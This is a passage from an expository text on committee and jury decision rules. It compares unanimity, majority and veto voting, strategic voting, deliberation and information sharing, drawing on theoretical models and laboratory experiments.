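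Delay can also be useful. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* describes a theoretical result by Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo, who showed that majority voting can lead a group to settle too early when the sum is likely to grow. Suppose three partners can sell their business for £90,000 now or £120,000 next year, and waiting costs them nothing. Each expects £40,000 from waiting. Under majority voting, one partner can propose selling now, give £40,000 to a second, keep £50,000 and leave the third with nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give £40,000 to each of the others and keep only £10,000, so the partners wait and share £30,000 more.

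### When members earn the same

Holding out makes less sense if everyone in the group gets the same reward. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, asked 20 groups of five students to watch a computer draw balls from an urn. Half the balls were red and half were blue until, at a random point within the first ten draws, 70 percent became one colour. The group had to work out which colour. A right answer earned 60 points, and the group lost a point for each draw between the change and its answer. Every group used majority voting for 30 rounds and unanimity for another 30.

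In Blinder and Morgan's first experiment, groups of students took an average of 6.34 draws to answer under unanimity and 6.85 under majority voting, and were right about 89 percent of the time under both. The researchers had expected unanimity to be slower. Under either rule, once three or four members agreed, the others almost always joined them. The researchers counted draws rather than minutes, so groups using unanimity may still have talked for longer. In a second experiment, the students set interest rates, and there was again practically no difference between the two rules.

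Unanimity did make a difference in an experiment reported in *Restraining free-riders* (Sauermann and Glassmann, 2014), even though members of each group again earned the same amount. The experiment put 344 students in Cologne into communities of four players. In some communities each player was one person, and in others each player was a group of three. In each of 15 rounds, a player received 20 points and could keep them or put them into a shared project, which paid every player half a point for each point contributed. If everyone contributed everything, each player would earn 40 points instead of 20, but whatever the others did, a player earned more in that round by contributing less. The groups of three voted repeatedly on their contribution until two members, or all three under unanimity, entered the same number.

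| | Individuals | Groups, majority | Groups, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution out of 20 | 13.19 | 12.79 | 10.41 |
| Decisions to contribute all 20 points | 49% | 40% | 25% |
| Average number of ballots | One person decides | 1.73 | 5.69 |

Under majority voting, the group's contribution followed the preference of its median member. Under unanimity, the member who wanted to contribute least also had a clear influence, more than the member who wanted to contribute most. Sauermann and Glassmann think that selfish people tend to be more stubborn, but they took this from personality research and didn't measure stubbornness themselves.

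The difference between the rules may be due to chance. The gap in contributions between majority and unanimity groups wasn't statistically significant over all 15 rounds, and it was only weakly significant when the researchers left out the last three, in which contributions dropped sharply. They also cite an experiment by Joris Gillet and colleagues on a shared resource, in which groups using majority voting were more competitive. It may matter that Blinder and Morgan's students could talk, whereas Sauermann and Glassmann's could only enter numbers on a computer.

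*Making Consensus Tractable* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2018) shows that repeated voting can also convey useful information in groups with a common interest. Suppose a large committee is hiring someone, and good candidates impress 90 percent of interviewers while bad ones impress 60 percent. A single majority vote would hire bad candidates as well as good ones. If the members can see the result and vote again, they will realise that 60 percent is too low for a good candidate and reject the person. A quota of about three-quarters would have the same effect, but repeated voting can also reveal how strong a member's evidence is. Someone with decisive evidence will keep voting against the majority, and the others can infer that this person knows something important.

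Mossel and Tamuz prove that a group that votes in rounds until it is unanimous always reaches agreement, and that each member's accuracy rises from one round to the next. They assume that members vote honestly, know how reliable everyone's information is, and can do difficult calculations. In a real group, a member who keeps voting no may have decisive evidence or may just be stubborn, so it helps to ask for reasons.

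### Acceptance and false consensus

Supporters of consensus often argue that members are more willing to carry out decisions they have all agreed to. Seeds for Change makes this point and adds that people leave voluntary groups if they don't feel valued. Van den Bossche likewise thinks countries are unlikely to comply with majority decisions that go against their vital interests. Both arguments are plausible, but neither rests on a comparison of similar groups that used different rules.

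A fair comparison would have to include proposals that the group didn't adopt. Suppose nine people consider ten changes. Everyone accepts four of them, and three members oppose each of the other six. If those three block the changes they dislike, a consensus group adopts only the first four, and everyone is happy with the changes it adopts. A majority group adopts all ten, which disappoints three people on each of the six contested changes. But the consensus group disappoints the six people who wanted each of those changes. According to Van den Bossche, the states whose investment agreement India blocked were very frustrated, although the WTO had not imposed anything on them.

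Members may also appear to agree when they don't. Resnick describes people who still see a serious problem but are too tired to argue and tell the others to do whatever they like. In another kind of false consensus, two people drop their objections to each other's proposals, and the group adopts both without fixing their faults. When a chair asks people to hum to show support, some hum along with the crowd, and the order of the questions can change how many do. Seeds for Change warns that quick agreement may mean some people don't feel safe or confident enough to disagree, which is more likely if other members have much more influence.

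Resnick's remedy is to track objections instead of people. A group should answer a serious technical objection even if the person who raised it has given up or left. Before declaring consensus, the chair should list the objections heard so far and how the group answered them, then ask for any others.

False consensus can make a decision look much safer than it is. In the earlier group of nine, whose members were each right 70 percent of the time, a six-to-three majority was right 93 percent of the time. If the three dissenters then give in without hearing any new argument, the minutes will show nine votes to none. If all nine had agreed independently, the decision would almost certainly be right, but here the chance is still only 93 percent.

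## How members vote differently under different rules

Members may also vote against their own judgment in a secret ballot, even when nobody is pressing them to agree. A vote matters only when it changes the outcome, and the decision rule determines when that happens.

Suppose three jurors each have a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, a wrong conviction is as bad as a wrong acquittal, and the defendant goes free unless all three vote guilty. A juror whose signal points to innocence would acquit if she were deciding alone. On the jury, her vote affects the verdict only if the other two both vote guilty. In that case, if they are voting according to their signals, two signals point to guilt and one to innocence, so the probability of guilt is 70 percent and she should vote guilty.

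The juror's vote makes no difference unless all the others vote guilty, so she loses nothing by voting as if they will, even if she doesn't expect them to. In a jury of twelve, that would mean eleven guilty signals against one innocent signal, or odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favour of guilt.

Proofs of Condorcet's theorem had usually assumed that members vote sincerely. Austen-Smith and Banks, in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), showed that sincere voting can be irrational even when everyone wants the same result. In their model, it is not a Nash equilibrium: when everyone votes sincerely, at least one member could do better by changing only their own vote.

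Whether sincere voting is stable depends on the quota, the number of guilty votes needed to convict. Suppose nine members have signals that are each right 70 percent of the time, and they regard the two errors as equally bad. If the others vote sincerely, a quota of five means that a member's vote decides the outcome only when the other eight split four to four. Those votes cancel out, so the member should follow his or her own signal. With a quota of seven, the vote is decisive only when six others voted guilty and two voted innocent, so the member should vote guilty even with an innocent signal. With a quota of four, it is decisive only when three others voted guilty and five voted innocent, so the member should vote innocent even with a guilty signal. Five is the only quota that gives these members no reason to vote against their signals, and it is also the most accurate quota when everyone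 votes sincerely.

### The unanimous jury in theory

If all three jurors followed the first juror's reasoning and voted guilty regardless of their signals, the other votes would contain no information, and a juror with an innocent signal should go back to voting innocent. In the equilibrium that Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer found in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), jurors with a guilty signal always vote guilty, and jurors with an innocent signal vote guilty with some probability *s* between 0 and 1.

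Let p be the accuracy of a signal and n the number of jurors. Each juror votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability G = p + (1 − p)s and an innocent one with probability I = (1 − p) + ps. A juror with an innocent signal will mix the two votes only if both are equally good when she is pivotal. If a wrong conviction is c times as bad as a wrong acquittal, this requires

(1 − p)Gⁿ⁻¹ = c × pIⁿ⁻¹.

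Solving for s gives

s = (pX − (1 − p)) / (p − (1 − p)X), where X = ((1 − p) / (cp))^(1/(n − 1)).

For three jurors with 70 percent signals and c = 1, X is the square root of 3/7, or 0.655. Then s = (0.458 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.196), or 31.4 percent. Each juror votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.794 and an innocent one with probability 0.520, so the jury convicts 50.1 percent of the guilty and 14.1 percent of the innocent.

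| Jurors | Guilty votes from jurors with an innocent signal | Unanimity convicts the innocent | Unanimity acquits the guilty | Majority, each error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14.1% | 49.9% | 21.6% |
| 9 | 77% | 20.0% | 48.0% | 9.9% |
| Very large | Almost 100% | 22.7% | 47.0% | Almost 0% |

Here, a jury of nine that must be unanimous convicts innocent defendants twice as often as one that decides by majority, even though people often defend unanimity as a protection for the innocent. Adding jurors doesn't help, because each juror becomes more willing to vote guilty as the jury grows.

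Unanimity is inaccurate even when members vote sincerely, and strategic voting can make it more accurate. Nine sincere jurors who had to be unanimous would be wrong 48 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for strategic jurors. Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that when members share a goal, the way of voting that serves the group best is always an equilibrium. Members who think about when their votes are pivotal can therefore make up for part of the damage done by a bad quota.

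The rate of wrongful convictions also depends on how jurors weigh the two errors. If they think a wrong conviction is ten times as bad as a wrong acquittal, those with an innocent signal vote guilty only 35 percent of the time under unanimity. A jury of nine then convicts 0.4 percent of innocent defendants and acquits 86 percent of guilty ones. A quota of six would convict 2.5 percent of the innocent, so unanimity protects them better. But jurors would vote sincerely with a quota of six, and it is still the best quota by their ten-to-one standard. In a large enough jury, a two-thirds quota produces fewer errors of both kinds than unanimity.

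Feddersen and Pesendorfer also assume that any disagreement leads to an acquittal. In many real trials, a jury must also agree to acquit, and a divided jury can lead to a new trial. Peter Coughlan showed in 2000 that unanimity works well under this version of the rule if retrials cost nothing. A juror with an innocent signal can vote to acquit without freeing someone who is probably guilty, because a lone vote to acquit only sends the case to another jury. If every new jury of nine got fresh signals and voted sincerely, the eventual verdict would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but reaching it would take about 25 trials on average.

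The evidence in the basic model is also unusually uniform, because every innocent signal is equally strong and none can outweigh several guilty ones. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) lets signals vary in strength and finds that unanimity isn't inherently inferior. Under unanimity, a few very low signals, meaning those that point most strongly to innocence, are enough to acquit, so the verdict depends on how informative the lowest signals are. If one juror in a large group is likely to notice proof of innocence, such as a date that puts the defendant in another city, giving every juror a veto makes good use of that information.

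### Do people reason this way?

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory with juries of three and six. Each juror saw one ball drawn from a jar, and the jury had to decide which of two jars the balls came from. Each ball pointed to the correct jar 70 percent of the time. Some juries needed a majority to convict, which meant choosing one particular jar, and others needed a unanimous vote. Some juries could deliberate, but the figures here come from those that couldn't.

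Under unanimity, participants with an innocent signal voted guilty 36 percent of the time in juries of three and 48 percent in juries of six. The theory predicts 31 and 65 percent. Participants seem to have understood something about being pivotal, and they voted guilty more often in the larger jury, as predicted, but the increase was smaller than the theory predicts.

Theory predicts that six-person juries will convict about 19 percent of innocent defendants under a unanimity rule and 7 percent under majority voting. But in the experiment, juries convicted 3 percent of innocent defendants under the unanimity rule and 30 percent under majority voting.

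Small mistakes can have opposite effects under the two rules. Suppose six jurors intend to vote as the theory predicts, but each sometimes votes the other way by accident.

| Chance that a juror casts the wrong vote | Unanimity convicts the innocent | Majority (four votes) convicts the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Under unanimity, most jurors intend to vote guilty, so accidents mostly add innocent votes, and a single innocent vote is enough to acquit. Under majority voting, most jurors facing an innocent defendant intend to vote innocent, so accidents mostly add guilty votes. Accidents also make unanimous juries acquit more guilty defendants. With a 20 percent chance of error, they would acquit 84 percent of them.

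Guarnaschelli and her colleagues explain both the individual votes and the verdicts with a quantal response equilibrium. In this model, people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, and they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. They also allow for one another's mistakes. In its most common form, the probability of voting guilty is

1 / (1 + e^(−λd)),

where d is the expected gain from voting guilty instead of innocent and λ measures how precisely people respond to that gain. If λ is zero, people vote at random. As λ grows, they approach the behaviour in a Nash equilibrium.

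The size of d helps explain why majority juries of six did so badly. A juror with an innocent signal is pivotal when three of the other five vote guilty. If those five vote sincerely, the six jurors hold three guilty signals and three innocent ones, so either vote is equally good. A juror who votes guilty by mistake therefore loses nothing on average and has little reason to avoid the mistake. But if several jurors make it, the jury will convict more innocent people.

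The balance between strategic votes and errors varies between experiments. In *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, Anderson, Holt and colleagues (2022) used juries of twelve, signals that were right 75 percent of the time, and payoffs that made a wrong conviction twice as costly as a wrong acquittal. When everyone voted at once under unanimity, people with an innocent signal voted guilty only 19 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 72 percent. The 19 percent is a rough estimate, with a margin of 2 to 40 percent. People with a guilty signal also voted innocent about a fifth of the time. At those rates, a guilty defendant would have a 0.4 percent chance of conviction, and the juries acquitted all 60 defendants, 21 of whom were guilty.

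In other sessions, jurors voted one after another and could see the earlier votes. In theory, this shouldn't matter under unanimity, because a juror who reasons correctly has already assumed that everyone else votes guilty. Yet jurors with an innocent signal now voted guilty 56 percent of the time. The juries convicted 17 of 52 guilty defendants and 4 of 48 innocent ones. Many people apparently find it hard to imagine being pivotal but respond sensibly when they see that the earlier jurors voted guilty.

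The sequential votes could also mislead people. In one trial, the defendant was innocent and eight of the twelve jurors had innocent signals, including the first four to vote, but all twelve voted guilty.

### A majority vote with a veto

Under unanimity, a juror with a weak doubt must either hide it by voting guilty or block the conviction. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose adding a third option. Members can vote yes, vote no or cast a veto, and a proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it.

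Suppose three business partners are considering a move to another city. Each has a signal about whether the move would be profitable, which is right two times out of three. Under unanimity, a partner whose signal is against the move still votes yes about a third of the time, and the group makes the right choice 65 percent of the time. With the third option, partners can vote according to their signals without blocking the move, and the majority is right 74 percent of the time.

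Now suppose one partner might have a sick parent and refuse to move however profitable it would be. That partner can veto the move under either rule. The others can still vote as if all three cared only about profit, because their votes make no difference if someone vetoes the move.

Bouton and colleagues prove that if members weigh the two kinds of error equally, nobody expects to do worse under the veto rule than under unanimity. This holds even after members have learned their own signals and interests, so in principle everyone could agree to switch. In numerical examples, the veto rule also did better when members weighed the errors differently. The two rules are equally accurate if a single bad signal outweighs any number of good ones, because anyone with a bad signal should then use the veto.

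The proof assumes that members use the third option, a plain no. If nobody else casts a plain no, one member's no can't change the result, and everyone may keep voting as they would under unanimity, so the group gains nothing from the new rule. Bouton and his colleagues consider this outcome unlikely, because a plain no becomes useful as soon as some members begin casting it.

The United Nations Security Council uses a similar rule. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The Charter's wording suggests that a permanent member's abstention should also block a resolution, but the Council has long treated abstention as a way to withhold support without using the veto. Between 1946 and 1997 it adopted 300 of its 1,068 resolutions without the explicit support of all five permanent members. In December 1973 it passed one on which all five abstained.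 The European Union introduced "constructive abstention" for its common foreign policy in the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam. A member state can abstain without blocking a decision, but if more than a third of the states abstain in this way, the proposal fails.

Seeds for Change describes consensus procedures in which members can express reservations or stand aside, and these options work in much the same way. But if members can only object or stay silent, consensus is equivalent to unanimity in Bouton and his colleagues' model, because each member has just two choices and one of them stops the proposal.

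### Testing the veto

The same researchers tested the rules in Bonn in 2012 and reported the results in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016). They ran 48 sessions with 18 students in each. In every round, the computer picked a blue or a red jar, each member of a group of nine privately saw one ball from it, and the group decided which jar it was. Everyone in the group earned more if the decision was right. Red was the default, so a blue decision corresponds to a conviction.

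In half the sessions, 70 percent of the balls matched the jar's colour. In the other half, 99 of the 100 balls in the blue jar were blue and 30 of the 100 in the red jar were red, so a single red ball was almost proof that the jar was red. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar in the last 25 of 50 rounds.

| Rule | 70% signals, predicted | 70% signals, actual | Red ball almost proof, predicted | Red ball almost proof, actual |
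|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 34.0% | 38.3% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with veto | 9.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 13.3% |
| Majority | 9.9% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 29.3% |

When signals were right 70 percent of the time, the veto rule was about as accurate as a majority vote, and groups using unanimity made three times as many mistakes. When a red ball was almost proof, majority voting did badly because eight members with uninformative blue balls could outvote the one with a red ball. Unanimity did slightly better than the veto rule there, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A group that doesn't know in advance which kind of evidence it will face would therefore do best with the veto rule.

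Participants understood the third option, the veto. In the sessions with 70 percent signals, those who saw a red ball cast a plain vote for red 94.5 percent of the time and a veto only 2.3 percent of the time. Under unanimity, people who saw a red ball voted blue 53 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 77 percent. Few mixed their votes as the theory describes. After seeing a red ball, about 31 percent always voted red and 41 percent always voted blue. Those who always voted blue may have been trying to compensate for those who always voted red, but a group of nine can't compensate fully if even one member always blocks after seeing a red ball.

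As in the juries of six, the unanimous groups rarely made the error that corresponds to convicting the innocent. They almost never chose blue when most of their balls were red. Their mistakes came from not choosing blue when they should have. Bouton and colleagues estimated from participants' votes that a group with five blue balls and four red ones would choose blue only 4 percent of the time.

Everyone in these groups earned the same amount for a right answer, so nobody had a selfish reason to cast a veto. The experiment shows that people can use a veto sparingly when they share a goal. In a group like the flat owners who had to pay for a lift, a member could use a veto to demand a better deal, and adding an ordinary "no" vote would not prevent that.

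### Acquitting when everyone votes guilty

Changing the quota may not be enough if the members and the rule's designer want different things. Kattwinkel and Winter (2026), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, consider jurors who are more eager to convict than the lawmaker is. Board members who favor mergers more than their shareholders do would raise the same problem.

In one example, nine jurors each get a signal that is right two times out of three. The jurors want to convict if at least three signals point to guilt, but the lawmaker wants at least five. If the lawmaker sets the quota at five, the vote of a juror with an innocent signal matters only when exactly four others vote guilty. If the others vote according to their signals, that means there are four guilty signals, which is enough for her, so she votes guilty too. The lawmaker can then no longer tell four guilty signals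 from five.

Kattwinkel and Winter prove that no procedure, including consulting the jurors one by one, is better for the lawmaker than convicting only if the number of guilty votes lies between a lower and an upper limit. If the conflict of interest is large enough, the court must acquit when all jurors vote guilty, unless the lawmaker does best to ignore the votes altogether.

The upper limit on guilty votes makes lying risky. A juror with an innocent signal knows that at most eight of the nine signals point to guilt. If the other eight jurors vote guilty, an honest vote from her leads to conviction, but a guilty vote brings the total to nine and frees someone who is almost certainly guilty.

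Suppose the jurors want to convict whenever the odds of guilt are better than 1 to 16, while the lawmaker thinks the two errors are equally bad. If three guilty votes are enough to convict, the jurors would vote honestly, and the court would convict 62 percent of the innocent and acquit fewer than 1 percent of the guilty. If the court convicts only on four to eight guilty votes and acquits on nine, the jurors still have no reason to lie. This rule convicts 35 percent of the innocent and acquits 7 percent of the guilty, including everyone for whom all nine signals point to guilt.

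Under a similar rule in the Talmud, a court had to acquit a defendant in a capital case if the judges unanimously found him guilty. The best-known statistical argument for such a rule is that perfect agreement can indicate a shared mistake. In Kattwinkel and Winter's model, the jurors' errors are independent, so a unanimous vote is the strongest evidence of guilt, and the only purpose of the acquittal is to give jurors a reason to vote honestly. For this to work, jurors must weigh two situations in which their vote could decide the outcome, and many participants in the jury experiments had trouble weighing even one.

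## What discussion before the decision changes

Jurors who can talk before voting can tell one another what they know, whereas the jurors in the last section's models had to infer it from how the others might vote.

The earlier jury of nine, with a shared goal and 70 percent signals, now holds a straw poll before the real vote. The poll doesn't count, and every juror reports his or her signal honestly. All nine then have the same information and draw the same conclusion from it. If the poll shows five guilty signals and four innocent ones, they all vote to convict, whether the quota is five, seven or nine. Under every quota the jury is as accurate as a sincere majority vote and is wrong 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent under unanimity without a poll.

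*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) showed that sincere voting can be stable once jurors can communicate in this limited way. If all jurors would want the same verdict given the same evidence, a juror who lies in the poll only misleads people who would otherwise have voted as that juror wanted. Coughlan concluded that unanimous juries then make fewer errors than juries under any other rule. In the example above, however, the error rate is the same under every rule, because the jurors vote alike however many votes a verdict requires.

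### Why most quotas become equivalent

Gerardi and Yariv (2006) proved a more general result in *Deliberative Voting*. When jurors can talk however they like before voting, publicly or privately and in one round or several, the set of possible equilibrium outcomes is the same for every quota except the two that require a unanimous vote, either to convict or to acquit.

If a jury can reach some result under one quota, it can reach the same result under another quota short of unanimity. The jurors can agree on the verdict during discussion and then all vote for it. No juror gains by voting differently, because one vote can't change a nine-to-nothing result unless the rule requires all nine. The jurors' reasons for telling the truth in the discussion are also the same under both quotas, because those reasons depend on how their words affect the verdict. Under unanimity, a single juror can undo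 the agreement, so some results are no longer possible.

Gerardi and Yariv give an example with four jurors whose signals are right 75 percent of the time. Two of them would convict if the probability of guilt is above 40 percent, and the other two only if it is above 60 percent. If two votes are enough to convict and there is no discussion, there is an equilibrium in which one of the jurors with the 60 percent threshold always votes to acquit and the other three vote according to their signals. The jury then convicts whenever at least two of those three have guilty signals.

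With a quota of three, the jury could produce the same verdicts only if the fourth juror always voted guilty. Her vote would matter when exactly two of the others voted guilty. If her own signal pointed to innocence, the evidence would be balanced, and she would vote to acquit because a 50 percent probability of guilt isn't enough for her. Discussion solves this problem because the first three can report their signals, and all four then vote for the verdict that at least two of those signals support. If the fourth juror refuses to convict, the other three votes are still enough.

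The result also covers choices among more than two options, including those made by plurality voting or the Borda count. If jurors never cast a vote that could only hurt them, the result requires some restrictions on their preferences. The main one is that no juror wants to convict, or to acquit, regardless of the evidence. During jury selection, courts try to remove people who do.

But the theorem only compares possible outcomes. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* points out that nothing guarantees members will share their private information when they talk. They might ignore one another, which is also an equilibrium. So two groups with different quotas could have the same possible outcomes and still reach different ones.

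### What happened when groups could chat

Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested this in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), with 549 participants in groups of nine. As in the other jury experiments, each person had a private signal about which of two options was right. One option needed five, seven or nine votes to win, depending on the treatment, and the other was the default. Some groups voted without talking, and others could chat freely by computer first. In some treatments all members earned money for the same decisions, and in others their interests differed. The table shows how often groups reached the wrong outcome.

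| Votes needed | Common interests, no chat | Common interests, chat | Differing interests, no chat | Differing interests, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 23% | 7% |
| 7 | 35% | 7% | 41% | 13% |
| 9 | 48% | 8% | 60% | 30% |

When members had common interests, chat removed the effect of the quota. It helped groups whose stricter quotas had been blocking too many correct decisions. It did not help groups that needed only five votes, presumably because a majority vote already used the signals well.

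When interests differed, chat helped every group, but unanimous groups were still wrong about four times as often as majority groups. Conflicting preferences seem a likelier main cause than lying. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) note in *A rationale for unanimity in committees* that participants with differing interests in this experiment were about as truthful as the others. But members who agree on the facts can still disagree about what to do, and under unanimity any one of them can insist on the default. This fits Gerardi and Yariv's theorem, in which unanimity is the exception.

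Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey also let some of their juries hold a straw poll. Participants revealed much of their private information, though less than Coughlan's theory predicts, and the poll removed most of the difference between majority voting and unanimity.

### Reasons to mislead the others

The straw poll works in theory because the jurors agree on how much evidence is enough. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, give an example in which the jurors disagree. Two of the three would convict only if all three signals point to guilt, while the third would convict if even one does.

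Suppose this third juror has an innocent signal. Her report in the poll matters only if the other two both report guilty signals, because otherwise they will acquit whatever she says. Two guilty signals are more than enough for her to favor conviction, so she falsely reports a third and the jury convicts. The cautious jurors can foresee this, so they will stop believing her. Coughlan showed that when members know that their standards differ in this way, no voting rule can ensure an honest poll.

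Jurors may have more reason to be honest if they are unsure of one another's standards. The third juror might be sitting with two people who are as quick to convict as she is. If all three signals point to innocence, her false report could persuade the other two to convict, which even she doesn't want. Lying is risky because, under majority voting, they can convict without her vote.

Let p be the accuracy of a signal and q the probability that any other juror is cautious. Under majority voting, a juror who is quick to convict will report honestly if

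((1 − q) / q)² ≥ p(1 − p) / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

The condition for cautious jurors is the same with q and 1 − q swapped. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, everyone has reason to be honest when q is between 43 and 57 percent. If signals are right 90 percent of the time, the range widens to 26 to 74 percent, because a juror with an accurate signal can expect the others to have seen similar evidence.

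Under unanimity, however, a juror can lie safely, because if she misleads the others and then learns that everyone else's signal points to innocence, she can still acquit with her own vote. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that under unanimity, fully honest discussion is possible only if everyone knows that all members would always draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Their argument also implies that asking committee members to declare their biases before a debate may make the debate less honest, since members then know whom they need to mislead.

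Honesty may be even harder to sustain in large groups. In *Deliberation and Voting*, Odora considers voters who would all favour the same candidate in some circumstances but divide along ideological lines in others. If such an electorate is large enough, truthful discussion is not an equilibrium under any voting rule.

Unanimity can also make people more honest, depending on what they disagree about. Breitmoser and Valasek study committee members who all want the right decision but have a personal reason to vote one way. An expert on a drug committee, for instance, may want a good drug approved but not want to be blamed for voting yes if it turns out to be dangerous. Under majority voting, the expert can exaggerate the evidence for the drug, let the others approve it, and vote no. Under unanimity, the drug passes only if the expert votes yes too, so exaggerating no longer helps.

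In their laboratory version, participants earned a bonus for voting for one particular option, whatever the group chose. Under majority voting, between 20 and 26 percent of them followed the expert's strategy of misreporting their signals and then voting for the bonus, compared with an estimated zero under unanimity. Groups that needed a unanimous vote also responded more to one another's messages and chose the better option more often. So a chair who worries about dishonest discussion needs to know whether members want different decisions or only want to avoid responsibility for the same one.

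### When discussion is costly

Chat in Goeree and Yariv's experiment was free. In *The Value of Consensus* (Puca, Saral and Sepe, 2023), groups of five had to decide whether to talk at all, and in some treatments they paid to do so. They had to guess which of two boxes of coloured balls a computer had picked. The paper compared majority voting with two kinds of unanimity. In one, a single member could impose the default. In the other, the group needed a unanimous vote for either option and otherwise made no decision, as with an American criminal jury.

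The researchers gave the members who could settle the decision control over the conversation as well.

| Rule | Members who must want to talk before discussion starts | Members who must want to stop before it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 | 3 |
| Unanimity for one option, default otherwise | 5 | 1 |
| Unanimity for either option, no decision otherwise | 1 | 5 |

When talk was free, majority voting and the jury-like rule did about equally well, and unanimity with a default did slightly worse. When members had to pay to talk, groups using the jury-like rule talked the most and were the least likely to choose the wrong box. Excluding the cases in which they failed to decide, they also made the best choice more often than majority groups. Their members didn't necessarily earn more, though, because they had paid for the extra discussion. This rule suits juries, since the public benefits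 from a correct verdict while the jurors do the work of reaching it.

Part of the jury-like rule's advantage comes from the study's design, which let one talkative member start a discussion under that rule but not under the others. A real committee could let any member open a discussion even if it decides by majority.

A group also has to decide when it has heard enough. If nine members want to listen to evidence for different lengths of time, a majority can end the discussion once the five least patient are satisfied, whereas unanimity keeps it going until the most patient member is. Using a theoretical model in *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues find that impatient members do more damage under majority voting, and that requiring more votes leads to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions.

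An experiment in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2020) supports part of this. Participants watched a screen that showed the probability that each of two answers was right, updated as evidence came in. A correct answer earned $2, and watching cost 40 cents a minute. The best strategy was to stop when one answer reached a probability of 81 percent. People deciding alone stopped at 77 percent on average, and accepted a lower probability the longer they waited.

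Groups of three that needed only two votes decided much faster and less accurately than individuals. Groups that had to be unanimous decided more slowly than individuals and were almost as accurate as the best strategy. To see how much of this came from mixing patient and impatient people, Reshidi and colleagues built artificial groups from the choices of people who had decided alone. The artificial unanimous groups behaved like the real ones, but the real majority groups were hastier than the artificial ones. Reshidi and colleagues suggest that people vote early under majority rule because they want a say in the result before the other two settle it.

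Majority groups were more accurate when they had to set the length of the search in advance. However, people who chose in advance tended to ask for too much information. Individuals asked for 42 seconds on average, when 30 would have been best.

### Facts that nobody mentions

A group can choose badly even when its members are honest, patient and unanimous, because they mostly talk about what they all already know. Suppose three interviewers are choosing between two job candidates. Anna has six strengths and Ben has four. All three interviewers know Ben's four strengths, but each knows a different two of Anna's, so they all prefer Ben. If they shared everything they knew, they would choose Anna.

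Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups often fail to uncover one by talking, partly because facts that more members know are more likely to come up. If each interviewer has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact known to only one comes up 30 percent of the time. On average, the group will hear 2.6 points in Ben's favour and 1.8 in Anna's, so the discussion will seem to confirm what everyone thought. Changing the voting rule can't help, because the members all favour Ben and he wins under every quota.

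Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, model the opposite situation, in which disagreement makes people speak. Each member starts with a random sample of the available facts and supports the option that more of those facts favour. Members who disagree with the current majority reveal every fact on their own side, and the majority sees no need to reply. Everyone then adds the new facts to their own and votes again.

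In one example, five facts favour the better option and four favour the other. Three members know three facts each, and two of them initially support the better option. The third reveals two facts the others hadn't heard, which changes both their minds. Everyone now agrees on the worse option, so nobody has a reason to mention the remaining evidence against it.

The table shows what happens in a very large group when 60 facts favour the better option and 40 the worse one.

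| Facts each member knows at first (an odd number) | First vote | After one round of discussion | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 39 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 41 to 63 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 69 to 79 | Right | Right | Right |

In the first round the minority reveals all 40 facts on its side. Members who know at most 39 facts can't have as many on the other side, so they all switch. If members know more, a few will happen to have over 40 facts for the better option. They hold out, become the minority and reveal their own evidence, which persuades everyone to switch back. But if members know 51 facts each, fewer than one in 10,000 will have over 40 for the better option, so a committee of ordinary size is unlikely to include one.

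In the model, the group would have all 100 facts and choose correctly if all members revealed everything in the first round, whichever side they were on. Bauer and Haret also find that a group can do better when the evidence for the better option is somewhat less prominent, because that option's supporters then begin as a minority and speak up. The model leaves out members who lie or refuse to believe what they hear, so it probably overstates how easily one side can convert the other.

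### Separating the talk from the vote

When a group does better than its members after a discussion, majority voting may be part of the reason, since it can correct individual mistakes without anyone changing their mind. Researchers in Rotterdam separated the two effects with 156 students in sessions of three. The students first made choices alone, then as a group, then alone again. The researchers calculated the result of a majority vote on the first individual choices and attributed any further change in the group's decision to discussion. They also ran sessions in which the students decided alone throughout.

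In one task, students chose between two lotteries, one of which was better by any reasonable standard, though this was easy to miss. Only about 40 percent chose it at first. Both voting and talking raised that share, and people who had learned from the discussion went on choosing well by themselves. But this happened only in the nearly 40 percent of groups where somebody pointed out why one lottery was better. The other groups did no better than students who never met. In the sessions with majority voting, students whose groups found the argument had already chosen differently from other students before they talked, so some of the improvement may reflect who was in the group.

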